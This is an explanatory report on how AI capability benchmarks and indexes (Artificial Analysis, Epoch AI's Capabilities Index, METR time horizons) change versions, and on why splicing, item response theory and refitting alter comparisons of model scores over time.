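| LiveCodeBench | Competition programming | v4.0, January 2026 | None |
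| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | v4.0, January 2026 | None |
| IFBench | Following instructions | v4.1, June 2026 | None |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | Customer-service agents | v4.1, June 2026 | τ³-Banking, itself replaced in v4.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Work at a command line | v4.1, June 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, then 4.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | v4.2, September 2026 | None |
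| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | v5.0, October 2026 | HLE-Diamond |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | v5.0, October 2026 | None |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | v5.0, October 2026 | None |

Only Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam have successors in version 5.0.1 of the index, current since November 2026, and neither successor continues the old scores. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, while the version 3.0 test had a few dozen, and Artificial Analysis runs it with different agent software. The company used 2,158 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but its successor, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions, 272 of them with images. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced the original test in January 2025 as the "final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind", and the index dropped it 21 months later.

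Newer tests have not lasted either. GDPval-AA, which asks models to produce documents and spreadsheets for 44 occupations, joined the index in January 2026. By June it had the largest weight of any test, 20%, but Artificial Analysis lowered that to 10% in September and removed the test in October. The company also cut AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had made public, which models may have seen in training, and it corrected or clarified faulty ones.

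Changes to the weights affect scores even when the tests stay the same. In January 2026 each of the four categories (agents, coding, science and general) counted for 25%. In June agents rose to 34% and general fell to 18%. By September both stood at 30%, and in October all four categories returned to 25%. Suppose one model is 10 points better in the general category, another is 10 points better in the agents category, and their other scores are equal. They would tie in January, the second would lead by 1.6 points in June, and they would tie again in September, without any change in either model.

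Smaller revisions can also change scores. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis updated one agentic test and replaced the AI models that grade answers in three others. Most scores moved by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). VentureBeat had reported that the company put the index's margin of error below ±1%, but that figure was based on repeated runs of some models, which cannot capture the effect of changing the grader.

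When Artificial Analysis launched version 4.2 of its index, it said it had "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable while several major models came out, but that the pace of progress now required a change. It also raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 40% to make cheating harder. Private questions reduce the risk of contamination, but models can still get better at the test.

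### Can a splice join version 3.0 to version 4.0?

Version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index dropped three tests on which the best models were nearing the maximum score and added much harder ones. According to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 90.1% on MMLU-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 96.9% on AIME 2025. On CritPt, a new test of research-level physics, the best model solved 11.6% of the problems. The top score on the index fell from 73 to 50, though no model had become worse.

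The simplest fix is the overlap splice from economic statistics, which multiplies every new score by a link factor. GPT-5.2 scored 73 on the old version and 50 on version 4.0, so the factor is 73/50, or 1.46. A later model's score of 70 on version 4.0 would then convert to 102, and a perfect score to 146, on a scale that ends at 100.

According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 on version 4.0 and 50 on version 4.3, a factor of about 1.30. Multiplying this by the factor between versions 3.0 and 4.0 makes each point on version 4.3 worth about 1.9 points on version 3.0. The highest score on version 4.3 at its launch in September 2026 was 53, which converts to just over 100 on version 3.0. By this method, the best models of September 2026 would make no mistakes on the ten tests used in 2025.

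Artificial Analysis rescored existing models each time it changed the version of its index, which provides more overlaps for testing the method. The version 3.0 scores in the table come from the news site Aigazine, and the version 4.0 scores come from The Decoder's report on that version's launch. The scores for versions 4.1 and 4.3 come from Artificial Analysis' July and September 2026 publications.

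| Model | Versions | Old score | New score | Link factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0 → 4.0 | 73 | 50 | 1.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 → 4.0 | 73 | 48 | 1.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.0 → 4.0 | 70 | 49 | 1.43 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.1 → 4.3 | 60 | 50 | 1.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.1 → 4.3 | 59 | 47 | 1.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.1 → 4.3 | 51 | 38 | 1.34 |

A splice is valid only if the link factor is the same for every model, but between versions 3.0 and 4.0 it ranges from 1.43 to 1.52. The two versions also rank models differently. Gemini 3 Pro was 3 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 on version 3.0 and 1 point behind on version 4.0. Any formula that gives higher converted scores to higher new scores will therefore be off by at least 1.5 points for at least one of these two models.

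The conversion factor between versions 4.1 and 4.3 is larger for weaker models. Applying Claude Fable 5's factor of 1.20 to GPT-5.6 Luna's version 4.3 score gives an estimated version 4.1 score of about 46, but Luna actually scored 51.

Version 5.0 contains a simple case that shows why this happens. The CritPt test now has 70 problems, and the index uses only the 40 that remain after the removal of 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. A model that solves those 30 and also 12 of the other 40 scores 60% on the full set and 30% on the hard set, a factor of 2. A model that solves the 30 and 20 of the others scores about 71% and 50%, a factor of 1.43. A perfect model scores 100% on both, a factor of 1. The factor falls as models improve, although not one problem has changed. For any model that solves all 30 easy problems, the correct conversion is not a multiplication but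 a straight line that starts well above zero:

full score = 30/70 + (40/70) × hard score

A straight line also does better than multiplication on the index itself. The line through Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna is old score = 22.5 + 0.75 × new score. GPT-5.6 Sol's actual old score was 59; the line gives 57.75 and multiplication gives 56.4. A check on a single model is weak evidence, but the line at least converts a perfect new score to 97.5, which is within the scale.

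### What a better conversion would need

The three published pairs of scores for versions 3.0 and 4.0 cannot support even a straight-line conversion, because all three models are at the frontier and their new scores are within 2 points of one another. Estimating a conversion requires models from across the whole range of ability. It also requires models of different kinds, because one trained mainly for agentic work will gain more from a switch to agentic tests than one trained mainly to answer questions. Some of these models should be held back to check the conversion estimated from the rest.

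A conversion between old and new test scores can be estimated only from models of intermediate ability. The newest models all score close to the maximum on the old tests, so those scores do little to distinguish them. The oldest models score close to the minimum on the new tests, and several models scored zero on CritPt at its launch. Applying the conversion to stronger or weaker models is extrapolation.

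Someone must also keep running the old tests with the same settings and grader. Artificial Analysis has continued to test new models on IFBench since removing it from the index, but it no longer reports results for MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench or AIME 2025. As a result, nobody can look up how a model from late 2026 would score on version 3.0. The company keeps all the test data, so it could still calculate this for any model that remains available. Results for individual questions would be more useful than totals, because analysts could compare models on the questions they have in common. Seven of the ten tests in version 3.0 carried over into version 4.0 and could have served that purpose. Artificial Analysis now charts long-term trends with a separate Progress Index, based on item response theory, which uses such common questions.

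Even with ideal data, the conversion would link scores that measure different things. Version 3.0 gave much of its weight to knowledge, mathematics and short programming problems. Version 4.0 added office work and the ability to admit ignorance. In national accounting terms, this is partly a change of definition, as in Nigeria.

### Other policies: yearly selection, open archives and a single permanent test

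The team behind Stanford's AI Index selects benchmarks for each annual edition and draws a separate line for each instead of combining them into a composite score, so adding a test leaves the old lines unchanged. The lines are linked only by human scores, which the team uses as a common reference. On ClockBench, for example, the best model read analog clocks correctly 50.1% of the time and people 90.1%, so the model scored about 56% of the human level. This comparison depends on good human data, which Akhtar and colleagues found to be often missing or inconsistent, so they left human scores out of their definition of saturation. Yearly selection can also distort the overall impression of progress. If editors drop tests that have levelled off and add tests on which models still have far to go, most of the lines in any edition will be steep, whatever the underlying rate of progress.

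Papers with Code applied almost no selection. Anyone could add results from published research to its leaderboards, and old leaderboards stayed in place when new ones appeared. This preserved a detailed record, but researchers had produced the results under different settings, and every series depended on one website. When the site closed, all the series stopped at once, including those for tests that were far from saturated.

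The TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers has used the same test since 1993. Its compilers rank machines twice a year by their speed on Linpack, a program that solves a large system of linear equations. The test has no maximum score, because the score counts arithmetic operations per second and operators can give a larger machine a larger system to solve. The leader of the first list reached 59.7 billion operations per second, and El Capitan, the leader in November 2024, reached 1.742 quintillion. These figures are directly comparable and show an increase of about 29 million times in 31 years, with no need to link scores from different tests.

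The drawback of this continuity is that Linpack has become less representative of what the machines do. It measures the speed of high-precision arithmetic, while many scientific programs spend most of their time waiting for data from memory, and AI training uses much lower precision. Many of the largest AI computing clusters are not on the list because their owners do not submit results.

The list's compilers responded by publishing results for a second test, HPCG, alongside the first. HPCG depends much more on how fast a machine can move data. El Capitan reaches about 1% of its Linpack speed on HPCG, and Japan's Fugaku reaches about 3.6%. Because operators run both tests on the same machines, users can see how far the two measures diverge. No single factor would convert one score into the other, because the ratio differs between machines.

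## Putting different tests on one scale with item response theory

When two pupils sit different exams, you cannot tell from their marks alone which pupil is better, because 55% on a hard paper may reflect more skill than 70% on an easy one. Item response theory (IRT), a statistical method developed for school testing, treats each mark as a result of both the pupil's ability and the exam's difficulty, and estimates both on one scale. Comparing AI models poses a similar problem, since models released years apart rarely take the same tests. Unlike a splice, which multiplies every score on the new test by one factor, IRT uses a curve to predict any model's score on any test from the model's ability and the test's difficulty.

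### The formula

For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI uses this curve:

expected score = σ(slope × [capability − difficulty]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and models two, three and four units above should score 88%, 95% and 98%. Each further unit adds less, and the expected score never reaches 100%, so the formula cannot produce the impossible scores that a splice can.

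The slope determines how steep a test's curve is. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21, so WeirdML's curve is flatter. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 more on ARC-AGI.

To work back from a score p to a capability, one solves the formula for capability:

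capability = difficulty + ln(p / (1 − p)) / slope

### Linking two tests through a shared model

Suppose model A took only an old test and scored 50%, while model C took only a new test and scored 73%. We can't tell from these scores alone how far apart the two models are. But model B took both tests, scoring 88% on the old one and 27% on the new one. Let both tests have a slope of 1, and let the old test have a difficulty of 0.

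1. A scored 50% on the old test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty, 0.
2. B scored 88% on the old test, which puts it 2 units above that difficulty, at 2.
3. B scored 27% on the new test, which puts it 1 unit below the new test's difficulty. The new test is therefore at 3.
4. C scored 73% on the new test, 1 unit above its difficulty, so C is at 4.

The scale also gives expected scores on tests a model never took. C should get 98% on the old test, and A should get 5% on the new one.

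Now suppose that B had scored 99% on the old test, with every other score unchanged.

| | B scores 88% on the old test | B scores 99% on the old test |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of A | 0 | 0 |
| Capability of B | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Difficulty of the new test | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| Capability of C | 4.0 | 6.6 |

C's estimated capability rises by 2.6 units even though none of its answers changed. The link is weak because B's score on the old test is close to 100%. If that test has 100 questions, one more mistake by B lowers C's estimate by about 0.1 if B scored 88%, but by 0.7 if B scored 99%. A single chance error or faulty question can therefore shift the estimates of every model linked to the old test through B.

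The example also assumes the slopes are known. If the old test's slope were 0.5, B's 88% would put it 4 units above the old test, and C would end up at 6. One shared model is not enough to estimate the slopes. Two are just enough, and analysts need a third to check whether the curves fit.

Real links work the same way. In data Epoch AI published for the index, GPT-5 mini at its medium setting scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a test of competition mathematics, and 19% on FrontierMath. With slopes of 1, FrontierMath would be about 2.7 units harder than OTIS Mock AIME, based on this model alone.

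### What goes into the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI once described the index as a combination of 41 benchmarks, but its *Included benchmarks* now lists 59, with scores for 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes 32 from outside leaderboards. For the other 14, mostly older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, it uses developer-reported scores. Leading models have saturated many of these older tests, but the tests still help place weaker models on the scale and link them to newer ones. The index still includes SWE-bench Verified despite its known flaws.

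Before fitting the curves, Epoch AI puts all scores on a scale from 0 to 1. It corrects for guessing, so 70% on a test with four answer options becomes 60%. It also corrects for known errors in a test. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in its lower tiers, which left a maximum score of 57%, so a raw score of 40% there becomes about 70%. If a model has several results on one benchmark, for example at different levels of reasoning effort, Epoch AI keeps the highest. This captures the model's best performance, but it favors models that people have tested more often.

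In November 2026 the index moved to a Bayesian fit, which Álvarez and Barry (2026) present in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* as a source of better-justified uncertainty estimates. A Bayesian fit gives a distribution of plausible values for each unknown quantity, instead of the single best value an ordinary fit gives. Epoch AI publishes the mean of each model's capability distribution as that model's ECI, with a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The fit estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the rise in the index over time doesn't come from an assumption that newer or larger models are better.

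Each benchmark has its own noise level in this fit, and the noise shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. For example, if scores on a benchmark with a slope of 1 typically miss the curve by 10 percentage points where the expected score is 50%, Epoch AI's formula implies that they should miss by 6 points at 90% and by 2 points at 99%. But the curve flattens faster than the noise shrinks, so the uncertainty in capability, which is the noise divided by the steepness of the curve, rises from 0.4 units at 50% to 0.7 at 90% and 2.0 at 99%. The fit therefore gives less weight to a shared model that scores near a test's ceiling, provided that other models also connect the two tests. If no others do, the uncertainty about the shared model carries over to every model beyond it.

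Perfect scores need special treatment, because no finite capability produces an expected score of exactly 100%. Epoch AI replaces anything above 0.999 with 0.999 and anything below 0.001 with 0.001. These cut-offs are arbitrary, but they affect the estimates. With a slope of 1, a score of 99.9% puts a model 6.9 units above the test's difficulty, and a score of 99.99% puts it 9.2 units above. Two weeks after the new method appeared, Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the published index depends on this choice.

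A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9 after the corrections. The earlier rule required four scores, even if all were close to 0 or 1. Models that meet the new rule keep all their scores, including the extreme ones.

The scale needs two fixed points. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models therefore have no uncertainty, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them.

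### Why old scores change

Epoch AI refits the ECI's whole history whenever it adds data. According to Epoch AI, a model's score can therefore shift even if nobody has retested it. In contrast, adding a new year to chain-linked GDP leaves the old growth rates unchanged.

In the worked example, suppose a new model, D, takes both tests and scores 73% on the old one and 27% on the new one. D's results imply that the new test's difficulty is 2, while B's imply that it is 3. A fit that weights both models equally gives 2.5, so C's estimated ability drops from 4 to 3.5. B's also drops, from 2 to 1.75, as a compromise between its two results.

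*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, used data from 2023 onwards in its main analysis and added around 100 older scores in a second analysis. With the older scores included, the estimate for GPT-5 fell from 2.65 to 2.61 on the paper's raw scale, and the estimate for GPT-4 rose from 1.60 to 1.62. The gap between the two models shrank by about 6%, although neither model's test results had changed.

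Such a revision to an anchor model's estimate can change other models' scores across the index. Suppose the raw estimates are 1.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.6 for GPT-5, the two anchors, and 3.0 for a newer model, which gives the newer model an ECI of 160. If fresh data lower GPT-5's raw estimate to 2.5, the gap between the anchors shrinks, but Epoch AI still sets it at 20 points, so the newer model's ECI rises to about 164.

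Anyone who compares scores published at different times can therefore mistake a revision for progress. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the same newsletter that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174. The 8-point difference would be about seven months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. But Epoch AI published its new statistical method between the two newsletters, so some of the difference may come from that change. Comparing scores from the same release of the index avoids this problem.

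### How much the scale depends on its makers' choices

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested an earlier version of the method, which used a least-squares fit. The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so fewer than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score. In the main analysis, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

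To check the effect of benchmark choice, the researchers repeated the fit 100 times, each time leaving out a random share of the benchmarks. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64, so the trend does not depend on a handful of tests. Leaving out benchmarks at random cannot correct a bias in the whole collection, though, and according to the paper, the collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

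The results also changed little when the researchers used a different benchmark to fix the scale. When they included models with fewer scores, most estimates stayed similar, but more were implausibly high or low.

The researchers also tried replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The two shapes predicted scores left out of the fit about equally well. The S-curve explained 86.4% of the variation and the straight line 86.8%, and both typically missed by about 10 percentage points. The data therefore cannot show which shape is right, as critics of the scale have argued.

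The choice of curve affects estimated distances most near the ends of a test. In the worked example, when B scores 88%, a straight line with the S-curve's midpoint slope puts C at about 3.4 instead of 4. When B scores 99%, the line puts C at 3.8 and the S-curve puts it at 6.6. Both curves rank the models in the same order, and they roughly agree on distances if the scores used to link the tests are near the middle of the scale.

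The paper also looked for signs that developers inflate the scale by training for particular benchmarks. It classed a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight major developers had ever reported a score on it, and compared 9 such benchmarks with 10 others, all from 2024 or later. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for group, or about two and a half months of progress at the average rate. Random splits of the benchmarks often gave gaps nearly as large, so the difference was not statistically significant. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the classification could miss benchmarks that developers trained for without reporting a score.

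The estimates for the hardest tests are the least certain because most models score close to zero on them, where the curve is nearly flat. The researchers think their method probably overstates these tests' difficulty.

The researchers checked their capability estimates against METR's time horizon, an outside measure. They fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both measures, and the line explained 85% of the variation among the remaining models. None of the paper's 38 benchmarks came from METR, so the two measures were based on separate test results.

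That is no longer true of the current index, because METR Time Horizons is now one of its 59 benchmarks. A model's time horizon affects its ECI, and may be a large part of the evidence for a model with only a few scores. Epoch AI has described the speed-up in its index during 2024 as consistent with a similar one in METR's series, but in the current index such agreement is partly built in, so it is not independent confirmation. A long time span also inflates correlations. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, and that METR's series, for example, may correlate highly with other benchmarks for this reason.

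### One capability or several

None of these checks tests the assumption that a single number can describe a model's capability. The simplest evidence for it is that benchmarks tend to rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the models in exactly the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, so the rankings largely agree even across tests of quite different skills.

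Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined differences between models that a single score leaves out. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then repeats this on the remaining variation. The first component gave positive weight to all the main benchmarks and captured about half of the variation. The second was only borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on it if they did well on agentic tests, such as The Agent Company and OSWorld, and poorly on tests of vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

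The evidence for this second dimension is modest. Many scores were missing, and the analysis estimated them from similar models, which may make the data look more regular than they are. But the pattern matches the errors of the one-number model. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether models can recognize places in images.

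Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant first component. One underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or models may have many separate abilities that rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores look nearly the same in either case, though Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for separate abilities. The difference matters for long series because, if the abilities are separate and developers began to concentrate on fewer of them, the abilities would stop rising together. The index would then come to mean something different, even if Epoch AI still calculated it the same way.

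Separate abilities can also distort a link between tests. Suppose the old test in the worked example consists of questions, the new one consists of agentic tasks, and B specializes in agentic work. An all-rounder that matched B's 88% on the old test might score only 12% on the new one, where B scored 27%. Linking through the all-rounder would put the new test's difficulty at 4 and C's ability at 5, while linking through B puts them at 3 and 4. B's special skill makes the new test look easier than it is, so the ability estimate for every model that took only the new test is too low.

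The assumption that one number can describe ability fails most clearly when people are placed on the same scale as AI models. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles but close to chance on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. Under the one-number model, a more capable test-taker should do better on every test, so no single scale can reproduce both results.

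In 2026 researchers outside Epoch AI extended the index to cover four abilities per test-taker and nine groups of human test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Each benchmark has its own weight for each ability, and the weighted sum of a test-taker's abilities determines the expected score. The researchers named the abilities fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering, after the benchmarks that depend on them most. The extended index predicted left-out scores far better than a version with one ability. The best AI models ranked above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but human experts still led on fluid intelligence.

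The extra detail requires more data. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fit produced different sets of abilities. To get a stable answer, the researchers required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every ability, and they favored fits in which each new model in a product line was better than the one before. The second assumption builds in some of the progress that such a scale is meant to measure. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten final runs placed the human groups differently from the other six, which shifted by months or years the dates when AI was projected to overtake some of those groups.

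Epoch AI shows different skills more simply, by publishing separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as its general index. According to Epoch AI, a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general score of 160, but less well on other benchmarks. The mathematics and software indexes use subsets of the general index's benchmarks, while the cybersecurity index adds many tests of its own. A model gets a score for a field only if it scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field.

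## Measuring capability in human working time

An ECI score of 160 is meaningful only relative to other models' scores. METR's time horizon instead uses a unit from outside AI, the working time of skilled people. Because the length of an hour doesn't change, this unit can in principle be used to compare models that never took the same test. But METR's estimate for a single model has shifted by as much as 57% when METR changed its set of tasks.

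### From human timings to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps.

1. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to complete each task as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. If there is no reliable time, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took.
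2. An AI agent attempts the same task, typically six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the success rate to the logarithm of task length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The curve has the same S-shape that Epoch AI uses for the ECI:

success probability = σ(β × [ln h − ln t])

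Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope, which determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Item response theory would estimate each task's difficulty from the models' results, whereas METR uses the human time in its place. Solving the formula for a different success probability p gives

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

If a model has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 1, it should complete 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of 8-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.5, its 80% horizon is 7.5 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ fourfold in the length of task they complete 80% of the time.

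A model with a 50% success rate may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 83% of all sets of repeated attempts had the same outcome every time, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Repeating the same tasks therefore adds little information, and the precision of a time horizon depends mostly on how many different tasks METR has.

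To get a doubling time, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the model's release date. As with the ECI, the models' scores are estimated without using release dates.

Time horizons are easy to misread because hours are a familiar unit. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original 2025 paper, addressed several misreadings in a note for METR in January 2026. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than people, so a 2-hour horizon does not mean that an AI system works alone for 2 hours. People also cannot necessarily hand over all their 2-hour tasks, because some work needs a success rate of 98% or more. The contractors who set the times start without knowledge of the project, so METR suggests thinking of a 2-hour task as 2 hours for a new hire. Bundling short tasks together does not make a longer task, so METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math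 problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### Version 1.1 and the models METR did not re-run

METR published its first series in March 2025, based on 170 tasks. By the end of that year the best models could do most of them, and only 14 tasks took people 8 hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The new suite had 228 tasks, including 31 that took people at least 8 hours. This narrowed the uncertainty for the strongest models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

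METR measured 14 of its 33 models again. The table shows the 50% horizons, in minutes, of seven of them.

| Model | First version | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

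The ratio of new to old values ranges from 0.42 to 1.55, far too widely to splice the two series with a single scaling factor. If METR had remeasured only Claude Opus 4.5 and scaled up its other estimates by the same 11%, its estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 would have been about 9.4 minutes instead of 3.6.

The changes also lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones, which made the trend line steeper. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, raising estimated growth from about 4.6-fold a year to about 6.9-fold. The two estimates have overlapping intervals and use slightly different sets of models. But METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and accepts that this slightly changes what it is estimating.

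METR left out 19 models, partly for practical reasons. Developers had withdrawn some of them. Others, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. Some had been so far behind the leaders at release that they would hardly have affected the trend. METR used its old testing software to run o1-preview and one version of GPT-4 on the new tasks just before they became unavailable. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, no one can create an overlap after the developer switches it off.

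For the years before 2023, METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 without converting them, and fitted one line through these and the new estimates for later models. This "stitched" trend doubles every 196 days, the same as the original. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both versions share the three earliest points, which strongly influence a line spanning almost seven years. Still, the join cannot change the long-run rate much. If the true values for the early models were half as large, the line would contain about one more doubling on top of roughly 13, which would shorten the doubling time by less than a tenth.

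METR also replaced its testing software in the same release and measured the effect of that change separately. It ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 289 minutes with the old software and 270 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 122 to 164. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. On the new tasks, three models had nearly the same horizons with either program. METR could therefore attribute most of the revision to the tasks and to chance.

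### The correction, the ceiling and the new tasks

In March 2026 METR removed a penalty on steep slopes that it had mistakenly included in its curve fitting and that made every curve a little too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line further to the right, which gives a longer horizon. According to a research note by METR, the correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. *AGI Progress Journal* had recorded a horizon of 870 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and the corrected figure was 719. The correction caused no break in the series because METR could apply it to stored results without running any model again. Changes to the tasks can't be applied to past results in this way.

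The same note found that failing very short tasks can raise a model's horizon. The S-curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so when Opus 4.6 failed some of them, the fitted curve became flatter. When the note's author replaced all the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A model that did strictly better would therefore have scored lower, so the horizon does not always rank models correctly near the top of the suite.

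By then the suite was close to saturation. None of its tasks took longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that took 8 hours or more. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra gave the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate could depend heavily on a handful of tasks. Excluding the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to just over 7 hours, and almost all of that drop comes from a few machine-learning optimization problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems, and the model also does well on similar private tasks, so METR regards the scores as probably legitimate.

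On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It did not publish time horizons for several other models from that period, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and it warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

METR moved to longer tasks in November, with a suite known as TH2. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reported a doubling time of about 110 days (3.6 months), equivalent to tenfold growth a year. This lies between the 131 days that version 1.1 gave for models since 2023 and the 89 days it gave for models since 2024. These figures cannot show whether progress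 sped up during 2026, because they cover different periods and tasks.

Plotting results from both suites on one chart without conversion may mislead, even though both are reported in hours. In the January revision, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% between two suites that had 155 tasks in common. As with the versions of the Artificial Analysis index, only models of intermediate ability, here those with horizons of a few hours, could link version 1.1 to TH2. For GPT-2 and its immediate successors, any link must still use the old 2025 estimates.

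Measuring how long people take also becomes more expensive as tasks get longer. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes estimating a task's difficulty from AI models' results and then converting that difficulty into human time. This would allow researchers to add benchmarks without a new human study for each one, but the human times would then depend partly on the AI performance they are supposed to help measure.

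### Why a tenfold increase is not always the same step

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. That means each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from 2 minutes to 4 or from 2 hours to 4. If the assumption holds, equal distances on METR's chart represent equal gains in ability.

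Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models by replacing the straight line with a flexible curve, shared by all models and fitted to the results. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. A 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 5-minute one, so a small gain in ability in this range makes a model's time horizon much longer. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

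To check that the new curve did not fit better merely because it was more flexible, they fitted it to four-fifths of the task families at a time and predicted the results on the rest. On average, it did better than the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models lie outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the two curves nearly coincide. The finding therefore affects how we interpret progress around 2023 and 2024 more than it affects the latest horizons.

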